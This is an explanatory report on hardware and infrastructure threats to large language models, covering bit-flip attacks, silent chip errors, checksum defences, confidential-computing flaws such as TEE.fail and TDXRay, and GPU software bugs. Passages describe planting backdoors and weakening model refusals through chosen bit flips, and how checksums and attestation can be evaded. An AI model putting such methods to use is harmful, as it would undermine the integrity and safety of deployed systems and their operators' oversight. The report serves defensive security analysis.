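One flipped bit can make a large language model useless, but most of its bits can flip with almost no effect. In most experiments that found such damaging bits, researchers changed them in software instead of attacking the memory. Errors that chips make without an attacker are better documented. At the rate measured by engineers at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, a training cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an error of this kind about every eight days.

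### Why most flips are harmless

The effect of a bit flip depends on which part of a number it hits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction M. The value is (−1)ˢ × 2^(E−15) × (1 + M/1024). For a weight of 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 30 (11110), and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. This example comes from *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), a study of attacks that need only one flip.

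BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and covers a much wider range, so the same flip does even more damage. Eight-bit integers (INT8) limit the damage because each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. A flip can change the weight by at most 128 times that scale, which is about the size of the largest weight the group can hold.

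| Format | Bit that flips | What 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Last fraction bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| INT8, with a largest weight of 1 | Top bit | About −0.5 |

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Most weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes the weight enormously larger or turns it into an invalid value. Only one bit in 16 has this effect. The GPUHammer flips that ruined image models hit the top exponent bit, while Lin and colleagues found that two flips in fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

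*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random damage on OPT-125M, a small language model, in INT8. In each of 500 trials with different random seeds, the researchers flipped 0.03% of the bits in its main weight matrices, or about 200,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) raised its perplexity above 100, which the researchers counted as catastrophic. They examined some of these failures and found single flips that could reproduce the collapse alone. A model's redundancy therefore protects it against most flips, but not against the few that hit a critical weight.

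### Searching for the ruinous bits

An attacker who can flip only a few bits needs to know which ones to choose. Most search methods use the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if a weight changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change a flip would make to the weight gives a rough estimate of the damage. The attacker ranks the candidate bits by this estimate, tests the top ones on a copy of the model, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats if necessary.

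The bit-flip attack introduced by Rakin, He and Fan in 2019 reduced the accuracy of the image model ResNet to 0.1%, no better than random guessing, according to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025). DeepHammer (2020) used Rowhammer to produce the flips in real memory. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that DeepHammer needed only 2 to 24 flips to compromise each of 11 network designs. MobileNet V2 lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while ResNet needed over 20.

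Researchers expected large language models to be more robust because they have far more weights. Yan and colleagues found some support for this. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 58.4% for one with 70 billion. Guo and colleagues showed that size helps much less against carefully chosen flips. They measured the accuracy of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

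| Attack | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | How the bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA | Llama 3 8B, INT8 | 3 | 67.3% | 0% | Simulated |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven models, BF16 | 1 | 53% to 77% | 0% | Simulated |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven models, INT8 weights only | 1 to 5 | 48% to 79% | 0% to 8% | Simulated |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 1.5 billion parameters | 1 | 73.5% | 0% | Rowhammer, according to the paper |

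Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gives usable answers. An operator would notice quickly. Guo and colleagues use "sneaky" to mean that their attack keeps the changed weight within the normal range of its layer. They considered only flips that met this condition, which excludes the 32,768 in the example, but still found between 8 and 53 bits in each BF16 model that could each push MMLU accuracy below chance on their own. The search took tens of minutes.

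These attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for open models and may be for some private ones. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) first found damaging bits in open language models, then flipped the same bits in models that combine those language models with image input. Accuracy fell by at least half in every configuration tested. Attackers may therefore be able to find weak points in a company's model by searching the open model it was built on.

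### From a chosen bit to a real flip

Simulations can flip any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only weak memory cells, usually in just one direction. At GPUThor's highest rate, roughly one bit in 23,000 is vulnerable. An attacker with a list of 50 bits that would ruin a model if flipped might have to try several hundred positions for the model in memory before one of those bits landed on a weak cell. An attacker who only wants to break the model has less need to search. GPUHammer ruined the image models after about eight random placements.

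Yan and colleagues claim to have flipped a chosen bit in a language model's memory in as little as 31.7 seconds, with a success rate of 100%. The claim is hard to accept without independent confirmation, because they report at most about 464 memory accesses per second, or about 30 in a refresh period of 64 milliseconds. Known Rowhammer attacks need thousands of activations in that time. The strongest evidence of physical attacks therefore still comes from image models, and the results on language models mainly show what an attacker could do by flipping the right bit.

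### Hidden changes in behaviour

A model that fails completely is easy to spot, so some attackers would prefer one that mostly works. *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack on language models and mentions another, SilentStriker, that makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language. It also reports that PrisonBreak, an earlier attack, weakened language models' refusals of harmful requests with fewer than 25 bit flips. Accuracy tests may not reveal these changes.

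An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a trained model by flipping bits, without poisoning the training data. A trigger in a picture might then make an image model identify a car as a bird. The OneFlip attack needs to flip only one bit to do this, at least in theory.

*ROBBIN* (2026) argues that the reported success of bit-flip attacks does not carry over to other memory chips. Hammering a row often flips unintended bits too, and one of those may be in an exponent and wreck the model. Earlier researchers chose the ideal bits first and did not account for the other bits that would flip on a particular chip. Their results typically reflect a single favourable outcome on one device.

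*BridgeHammer* (2026) accounted for this problem when planting backdoors through memory that a CPU shares with an integrated GPU. It designed each backdoor for the flips that a particular memory chip produces. This makes the attack more reliable but harder to repeat, because the attacker has to prepare again for each machine. A backdoor planted by poisoning, by contrast, is present in every copy of the model.

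### Chips that compute wrongly on their own

Meta's training of Llama 3 provided early public evidence of silent data corruption in large training runs. The training used 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Most of these were ordinary failures, but *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption. Those six were about 1.4% of Meta's unexpected interruptions, and the count could not include errors that never stopped the run. *LLM-PRISM* also cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

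*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for those hidden errors in ByteDance's training jobs. Across 35 million GPU-hours, its detection system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. At the same rate, a run the size of Llama 3's would have about 11 incidents, nearly twice as many as Meta identified, though the chips and workloads may differ. The rate also fell as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

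Testing GPUs before using them isn't enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), another team with ByteDance researchers, studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after around a year of use. Some GPUs made mistakes only with certain programs or ranges of numbers. Error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

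Zheng and colleagues say that ECC protects GPU memory and that memory was not the source of their cases. Lei and colleagues, however, found an intermediate value that changed by one bit in HBM without triggering ECC. This wasn't an attack, but it shows that ECC can miss a single flip in data-centre memory that it should correct.

### How a silent error affects training

During training, an error can affect every later version of the model. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced NaN ("not a number"), an error value that spreads through later calculations. Others caused brief jumps in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, or permanently changed the weights.

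In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models. The most lasting damage came from faults in the queries and keys, the values used to compute how relevant each earlier token is. These faults barely changed the loss at first. Faults in most other parts caused bigger jumps, but later training on correct values largely repaired the damage. An operator who watches only for sudden jumps in the loss may therefore miss the most harmful errors.

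Silent errors also take a lot of time and computing to trace. In one case Zheng and colleagues describe, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in some runs but not others, and at different steps each time. Engineers usually suspect a software bug first and can spend weeks looking for one. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault shows up in only 0.01% of attempts, finding the faulty GPU by repeating the work could take almost three times as much computing as training the model.

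### Telling a fault from an attack

An attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary hardware fault because both may leave no evidence except wrong numbers. An operator who finds a corrupted model might replace the GPU and never check who else was using it. A company could also spend weeks looking for an intruder when the cause is a worn-out chip.

Where the errors recur can help distinguish a defect from an attack. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from persistent defects and could recur on the same GPU. Corruption that appears on several healthy GPUs, but only when a particular tenant is present, would be more suspicious. Failing to reproduce the error proves little either way. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, only one run went wrong.

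When wrong values appear in a private training cluster, a faulty chip is a more likely cause than an attack, because outsiders normally can't run code there. An attack is more plausible on a shared inference server with vulnerable memory. Because faulty chips can corrupt values too, even a company that shares its hardware with no attackers has good reason to check for wrong values, and some of the same checks can detect an attack.

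### Checking the arithmetic

The simplest way to detect a wrong calculation is to do it twice, but this roughly doubles the work. AEGIS reduces the extra work by using repetition that already occurs. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate values and computes them again later. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two results, and this method found 12 of the 18 incidents.

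For matrix multiplication, AEGIS can also use a checksum. If C = AB, then the row sums of C should equal A times the row sums of B. In symbols, (AB)1 = A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones. This check takes far fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the system has to ignore small differences. Lei and colleagues found that the smallest errors BF16 checksums could reliably detect were about 10,000 times as large as those 32-bit checksums could detect.

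In production, AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, which kept the slowdown in training to 0.86%. In tests, checking all of them slowed training by an average of up to 2.35%. More detailed monitoring can be impractical. Zheng and colleagues measured an overhead of 683.9% when they checked the output of every GPU kernel, compared with 4.3% when they checked only the data that GPUs exchanged.

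Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys, and watch for unusual changes in the size of values elsewhere. They also multiply the gradients by a power of two during training. This sets more exponent bits to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. When a check finds an error, the software can repeat the last training step or return to an earlier checkpoint. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the step effectively limited the damage.

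However, these methods cannot detect a weight that was wrong before the calculation began. If an attacker has flipped a bit in B, both sides of the checksum use the same damaged B and still agree, and repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer.

### Checking and restoring the weights

Weights normally stay the same while a model serves users, so software can calculate a checksum when it loads them, then recalculate it later and compare the two. A typical dense model reads all its weights to generate each token, so a full check needs about as much memory traffic as one extra generation step. This adds little traffic if the check runs once a minute, but corrupted weights could still affect the model's answers between checks.

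*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a system that detects and repairs bit flips with a runtime overhead of about 1% to 7.7%. The system detected up to 99% of single flips and nearly all cases with more than two flips. These rates are reassuring for random faults, but an attacker who knows the method could look for the flips it misses.

Checks on weights also leave other data unprotected. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies bit flips in a shared block of the KV cache. The cache changes with each conversation, so there is no fixed original to compare it against. GPUBreach altered the cuBLAS library and left the weights intact. An attacker who can write to all of GPU memory might also alter a checksum stored there, or restore the weights just before a check.

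Weight clipping limits each weight to the original range of its layer. It would stop a weight of 0.5 from becoming 32,768, but not the flips that Guo and colleagues chose to stay within that range. *BitHydra* (2025) tested clipping against an attack that makes a model's answers extremely long and therefore expensive. With clipping, 79% of the tested DeepSeek-R1 model's answers still reached the maximum length. Fine-tuning each model to move its critical bits did not stop the attack either, and answers still averaged more than 1,775 tokens on every model.

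Periodically reloading the weights removes flips even if nobody has detected them. The software must read a clean copy from storage, because the operating system may have kept the damaged copy in memory and could supply it again. Large models take time to load, so a service may need a second copy of the model to answer users meanwhile. Reloading does not fix the weak memory cells, so an attacker who has already found them can try again. Loading the weights into a different part of memory each time would make a precise attack harder to repeat.

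## Whether confidential computing closes the gap

Confidential computing, which runs software inside a TEE, prevents the easiest kind of theft, in which an operator copies prompts or weights straight from memory. It is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could steal the keys used for Intel's attestation with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, they passed the checks for a protected AI service while running it without protection.

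### What the hardware promises

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. Cloud companies have since moved towards confidential virtual machines, which protect an operating system and everything running on it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *RealmEye* (2026) describes these virtual machines as a good fit for AI in the cloud, because a whole language model service can run inside one without major changes to the software.

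The CPU gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is readable only inside the CPU chip. The hypervisor and the host's operating system never have the key. If the machine has a suitable GPU, the protected area extends to it over an encrypted link.

Before sending anything secret, a user or model owner asks for an attestation. On an Intel machine with an NVIDIA GPU, this consists of a signed statement, called a quote, about the virtual machine and a separate signed report about the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys for its encrypted link only after the attestation succeeds. The service that holds the key to the weights can also withhold that key until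 then.

Sources disagree about whether the hardware also detects tampering. The Blackwell paper says the hardware detects memory that has been corrupted, remapped or replayed, meaning replaced with an old encrypted copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that the move to server processors removed integrity guarantees and replay protection. The two papers may be describing different attackers. Access checks in the CPU can stop the host's software from changing protected memory, but they do not stop someone who alters signals on the memory bus.

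A TEE also does not protect against an intruder who is already inside it. A confidential virtual machine runs a full operating system with network services, and an attacker who exploits a bug in one of them can copy the weights. *RealmEye* points out that the hardware protection also hides the intruder, because the hypervisor cannot inspect the machine's memory for signs of an attack.

### How NVIDIA extends the protection to a GPU

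NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it publishes few technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) therefore reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by monitoring the open parts of NVIDIA's software on an H100 and comparing the results with the company's patents.

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot reach. A firewall also hides most of the control registers, which an administrator can normally use to inspect and change the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register area in steps of four bytes. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those 1,042 locations do and why they have to stay visible.

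The GPU reaches its protected state in several steps:

1. Small security processors on the GPU start one after another, and each piece of firmware has to carry a valid signature before it can run.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, so that different engines, directions of transfer and levels of privilege use different keys.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report, signed with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip during manufacturing and from measurements of its firmware.
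4. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and asks NVIDIA's servers whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the report's measurements of the firmware and settings with NVIDIA's list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. To send the GPU a prompt, software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside the protected region. Each transfer uses a new counter value, so the same data encrypts differently every time and an attacker cannot resend an old message.

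The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU needs them constantly and that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. Only access controls keep other software out. A physical attacker would have to probe connections inside the GPU's package, an attack NVIDIA's threat model excludes. Gu and colleagues say such an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

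Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the CPU and GPU. The main command channel encrypted the contents of commands but not many of their headers. A malicious host could follow the progress of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. The duration of some transfers revealed their size. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected, so a host could tamper with them.

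The researchers did not report recovering a prompt or a weight through any of these gaps. But the route that carries prompts and weights is the most important part of the design, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check because it runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. The researchers could only infer how it works, and they rated its security as unknown.

For models that need several GPUs, protection also depends on the hardware generation. Jain and colleagues describe the NVLink connections between GPUs as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report instead that Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons and that encryption begins with Blackwell. An owner who splits a 70-billion-parameter model across several H100s should probably assume that traffic between the GPUs can be read.

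| Where the data is | Protection | What an attacker may still learn or reach |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encryption with the virtual machine's own key | Whether a value at one address has changed or repeated |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encryption that changes with every message | Some headers, completion signals and timing |
| GPU memory | Firewall and access controls | Unencrypted data, for someone who can probe inside the package |
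| NVLink between GPUs | Encryption on Blackwell | On Hopper, partial results of the calculation |

### The weakness behind TEE.fail

The problem in the first row of the table turned out to be the most serious. Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data) while the key stays the same. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where c is the ciphertext, v is the value, P is encryption with the secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and m is a mask that depends only on the address.

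An observer who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address therefore knows that the value is the same, even without decrypting it. Chip makers accepted this because preventing it adds overhead. SGX on personal computers mixed a number that changed with every write into the encryption, but the CPU had to store and check those numbers. That design supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. The 140 GB model in the earlier examples would need more than 250 times as much memory as the older design could protect.

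Knowing that two values are equal reveals little about most weights, because a 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations for an attacker to list. The method works when a program writes one of a few known values, as software for digital signatures does.

To sign with ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a program multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by a secret number k, which is different for every signature. For speed, it divides k into short pieces and looks each one up in a small table. If each piece has four bits, the table has only 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program filled the table. They then matched the ciphertext of each later lookup to an entry, which gave them that piece of k.

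Once the attacker knows k, they can compute the private key from the signature (r, s) as (sk − h)/r modulo n, where h is the hash of the signed message and n is the size of the group of points on the curve. The researchers obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signature. Programmers already write signature code so that its timing and memory addresses do not depend on the secret, but this does not help when the ciphertext of the data reveals the secret.

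### How a cheap device defeated attestation

Chuang and colleagues observed the memory traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They built their setup for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated second-hand signal recorder. An earlier attack of this kind had cost about $170,000.

The attack also requires control of the host's software. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, and the interposer could observe only one channel. The researchers modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel, and repeatedly emptied the cache so that the CPU had to read the data from memory again. A dishonest operator has this level of control, but a technician with access only to the server room may not.

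Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted an Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign quotes for both SGX and TDX. They extracted the program's key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false quotes on any computer, including one with no working TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus.

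Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms that use DDR5, the current type of server memory.

The researchers tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary containers inside TDX. Without breaking NVIDIA's encryption or extracting a key from a GPU, they presented a forged TDX quote together with an NVIDIA attestation obtained from a different computer. Two applications, one hosting programming notebooks and one providing an interface to a language model, passed the checks although neither was running in a TEE.

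The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere. The user relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm that it is connected to that GPU, so an attacker who forges the machine's quote can falsely claim the connection. The user would then send prompts to an ordinary computer whose owner could read them and alter the answers.

The same trick could in principle expose a model's weights. A key management service that accepted a forged quote would encrypt the weights' decryption key so that the attacker's program could read it. A dishonest host that already stored the encrypted weights could then decrypt them all at once, without leaking 140 GB through a slow side channel. None of these studies demonstrated this, but it follows from how such services authorize the release of keys. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of TEE.fail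 being used outside research.

Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, preceded TEE.fail by a few weeks. Intel describes both as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by the same group as TEE.fail, used an interposer to record ciphertexts and match them to known values. TEE.fail extended this method to DDR5. Battering RAM's interposer changes addresses instead of only recording traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that it maps several memory addresses to one physical location, which the attacker exploits to extract secrets. Both methods rely on deterministic encryption, so replacing DDR4 with DDR5 does not remove the underlying problem.

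### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope, and refers readers to the technical paper that set out the limits of SEV-SNP.

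The best argument for the vendors is that they stated these limits before anyone bought the product. Every physical defence fails at some level of effort, and a data centre already has guards, cameras and locked racks. Within those limits, a TEE still protects against an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely and an administrator who works only through software. Both kinds of attacker are more common than one with physical access to an open server. Researchers often accept the same limits. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to keep prompts private from a cloud provider, excludes physical attacks and side channels as standard practice for confidential virtual machines.

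Customers can object that the operator guarding the building is often the party they bought the product to keep out. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the protection depends on the operator not tampering with the memory slots. The low cost of these attacks also weakens an older defence of TEEs, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

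It is also hard for customers to tell which attacks the vendors promise to protect against. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand an attacker who has physical access to the host and tampers with traffic on the PCIe bus. Intel and AMD do not promise protection if the same attacker probes a memory slot instead. The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, so the weaker promise limits the whole system.

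The vendors did not hide the exclusion, but a remote customer cannot learn from an ordinary attestation who has access to the machine, and so cannot check whether the guarantee's condition is met.

Physical access by an attacker is most plausible in decentralised computing networks, where anyone may join with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such network, Secret, whose nodes all shared a single master key. Extracting a private key from one node gave them the master key and access to the whole network's confidential data. A decentralised AI service that gave every node the same key to a model would have the same weakness.

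At a small company that rents out GPU servers, one employee may control both the building and the software. At a large cloud provider, an insider would have to fit the device without being noticed and also modify the host's operating system, tasks that usually belong to different teams. A state that can compel the provider could arrange both. RAND introduces confidential computing at the security level meant to stop state-backed groups, so some of the attackers it recommends TEEs against could realistically get to the hardware.

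Securing the data center does not fully solve the problem either, because attackers can extract a key from their own machine and use it to sign false quotes elsewhere. If a customer's software accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor, the attacker needs only to redirect the customer's connection to a different computer, which can happen even if the customer's cloud provider has done nothing wrong.

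### What a malicious host can learn without opening the server

Some attacks need only control of the hypervisor. On AMD processors without the newer feature that hides ciphertext, host software can read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory and look for repeated values. Yuan and colleagues used this method to steal a neural network's functionality, though not its exact weights.

A network writes intermediate results to memory as it runs, and whether a result repeats depends partly on the weights. HyperTheft records these repetitions and feeds them to a second network, which produces weights for a substitute model. The attacker trains the second network beforehand on their own models. In the tests with handwritten digits, Yuan and colleagues set aside two digits and trained the second network on models for 28 tasks made from pairs of the other eight. After observing the victim's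 model process a single input, the attacker generated a substitute that could tell the two unseen digits apart.

For tasks with two categories, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. A single substitute for a ResNet image model with ten categories reached only 68% to 73%. Combining the answers of 21 substitutes by vote raised accuracy to between 91% and 94%, about the same as the original's.

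Those numbers are impressive for an attacker who never queries the model, but they concern small, narrow models running on a CPU. For the largest type tested, a vision transformer, the TEE held only some of the layers, and the attack recovered only those. The traces for the smaller models came from a simulation because the precise recording tool did not yet work with AMD's latest firmware. It is unclear whether a single recording could capture enough to reproduce a language model, which performs a huge range of tasks. A model on a GPU also keeps most of its intermediate results in GPU memory, where an attacker using this method cannot observe them. *Cipher Steal* (2025) uses the same leak to recover a network's inputs, which may be a greater concern for users.

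Keeping only part of a model in a TEE, as in the vision transformer test, saves time but adds risks. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found a weakness in language model designs that reuse a fixed set of precomputed secrets to speed up encryption.

The most relevant recent result for language models is *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google. A malicious host cannot read a TDX virtual machine's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares caches with the virtual machine. *TDXRay* combines four ways of detecting activity to record which small blocks of memory the virtual machine uses. The researchers used these recordings of tokenization and embedding lookups to infer a user's prompts to a LLaMA model. The earlier attacks on personal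 computers exploited similar lookups, but here the attacker controls the whole host.

Moving the embedding lookups to a GPU would hide them from this attack, but prompts could still leak through tokenization on the CPU. Moving tokenization to the GPU as well, as GRAPHTOK does for speed, might therefore help protect prompts.

Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026), its notice about the attack, that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of leak if developers follow the company's guidance on side channels. They would have to write tokenizers whose pattern of memory accesses does not depend on the text. Cryptographers have written code this way for decades, but authors of machine learning software generally have not. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from SGX by exploiting memory accesses that depended on the data, and found similar code in popular machine learning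 frameworks. It calls for the kind of checking that cryptographic libraries already receive.

Intel's own fixes have not always worked. A host can learn much more about a virtual machine if it interrupts the machine after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping. Intel added a defence against this in version 1.5.06 of the TDX software, but *TDXploit* bypassed it with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than attackers had achieved without the defence. Google's security review, *Intel TDX 1.5 full report*, acknowledged the risk of leaks through memory access patterns but excluded them from its scope. A favourable review of a TEE may therefore not cover the leaks that TDXRay exploits.

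### Fixes on offer

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing CPUs. A lasting fix would make the ciphertext change with every write. SGX on personal computers did this for 512 MB of memory, but the fix would have to cover hundreds of gigabytes. Chuang and colleagues say this needs more work, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Software can disguise repeated values, for instance by mixing in random data before each write. Chuang and colleagues recommend such measures but expect them to add substantial overhead.

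NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are working on trusted I/O, which would let an approved GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffer and probably some of the exposed headers and signals that Gu and colleagues found. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers still used the staging buffer when Gu and colleagues last checked. Trusted I/O would not change how CPU memory is encrypted, so it would not stop TEE.fail.

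The most practical response to forged attestations is to require more than proof that a chip is genuine. Some decentralised services have begun to check that a machine is in a recognised data centre. A stricter method is to keep a list of individual CPUs known to be in secure places and refuse all others. An attacker could then no longer use a key stolen from a privately held machine to gain access to a model hosted elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* proposes a way for organisations to vouch for machines across different kinds of TEE.

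These checks make the customer rely on the operator again, though for less than before. Without a TEE, a model owner has to trust every administrator who can log in to the host. A TEE combined with a list of approved machines narrows this to whoever controls physical access to those machines, although a malicious host may still learn something from memory access patterns. This is a substantial improvement for a company that rents from a large cloud provider, but it helps much less when someone sends prompts to a stranger's server.

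## Hardware and software routes to the same goal compared

For most of an attacker's goals, a software route takes less effort than the best hardware route and yields more. A bug in the software that connects containers to GPUs can give one tenant control of the whole machine, and an attacker can use a stolen key from another continent. Hardware flaws matter more when the attacker already runs code on a shared machine, owns the device, or cares more about leaving no trace than about saving effort.

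### Bugs in GPU software

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPU, and many cloud AI services depend on it. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw that Wiz found in the toolkit in 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full privileges on the host. This program accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could use them to gain root access to the host. From there, an attacker could read or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine.

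GPUBreach also gives the attacker root access, but it needs a vulnerable card with ECC off, hours of searching for a usable bit flip, and kernel addresses from a separate leak. Wiz's attack needed a small program and a three-line build file, and did not depend on the card's memory type.

The software flaw was also easier to repair. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Operators who could not update immediately could switch off the affected feature. By contrast, the owner of a card with weak memory cells can make Rowhammer attacks harder but cannot remove the cells.

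However, similar bugs keep appearing. Wiz had found another way to escape the toolkit's containers in 2024, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a newer flaw that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat scores its severity at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for NVIDIAScape, and rates the attack as complex. Version 1.19.1 of the toolkit fixes the flaw.

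Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, but that barrier also depends on NVIDIA's software. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, which lets virtual machines share a GPU. A malicious guest might be able to use the flaw to take over the hypervisor. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that one update fixed 14 flaws, the worst of which (CVE-2026-24187) had a severity score of 8.8. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, that flaw affected the Virtual GPU Manager and the Linux driver for both gaming and data-centre cards. It therefore affected many more kinds of GPU than researchers have successfully attacked with Rowhammer.

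People who rank software threats above hardware ones usually have poisoning and prompt injection in mind, but bugs in drivers and container tools break the same isolation as hardware flaws. Wiz argues that security teams should prioritise such "old-school" infrastructure vulnerabilities over futuristic AI attacks. Wiz has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for finding these vulnerabilities, but the comparison with GPUBreach supports it.

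### Stolen credentials and stolen models

An attacker with valid credentials does not need to exploit a bug. Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that someone used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts in early October 2026. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group motivated by money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

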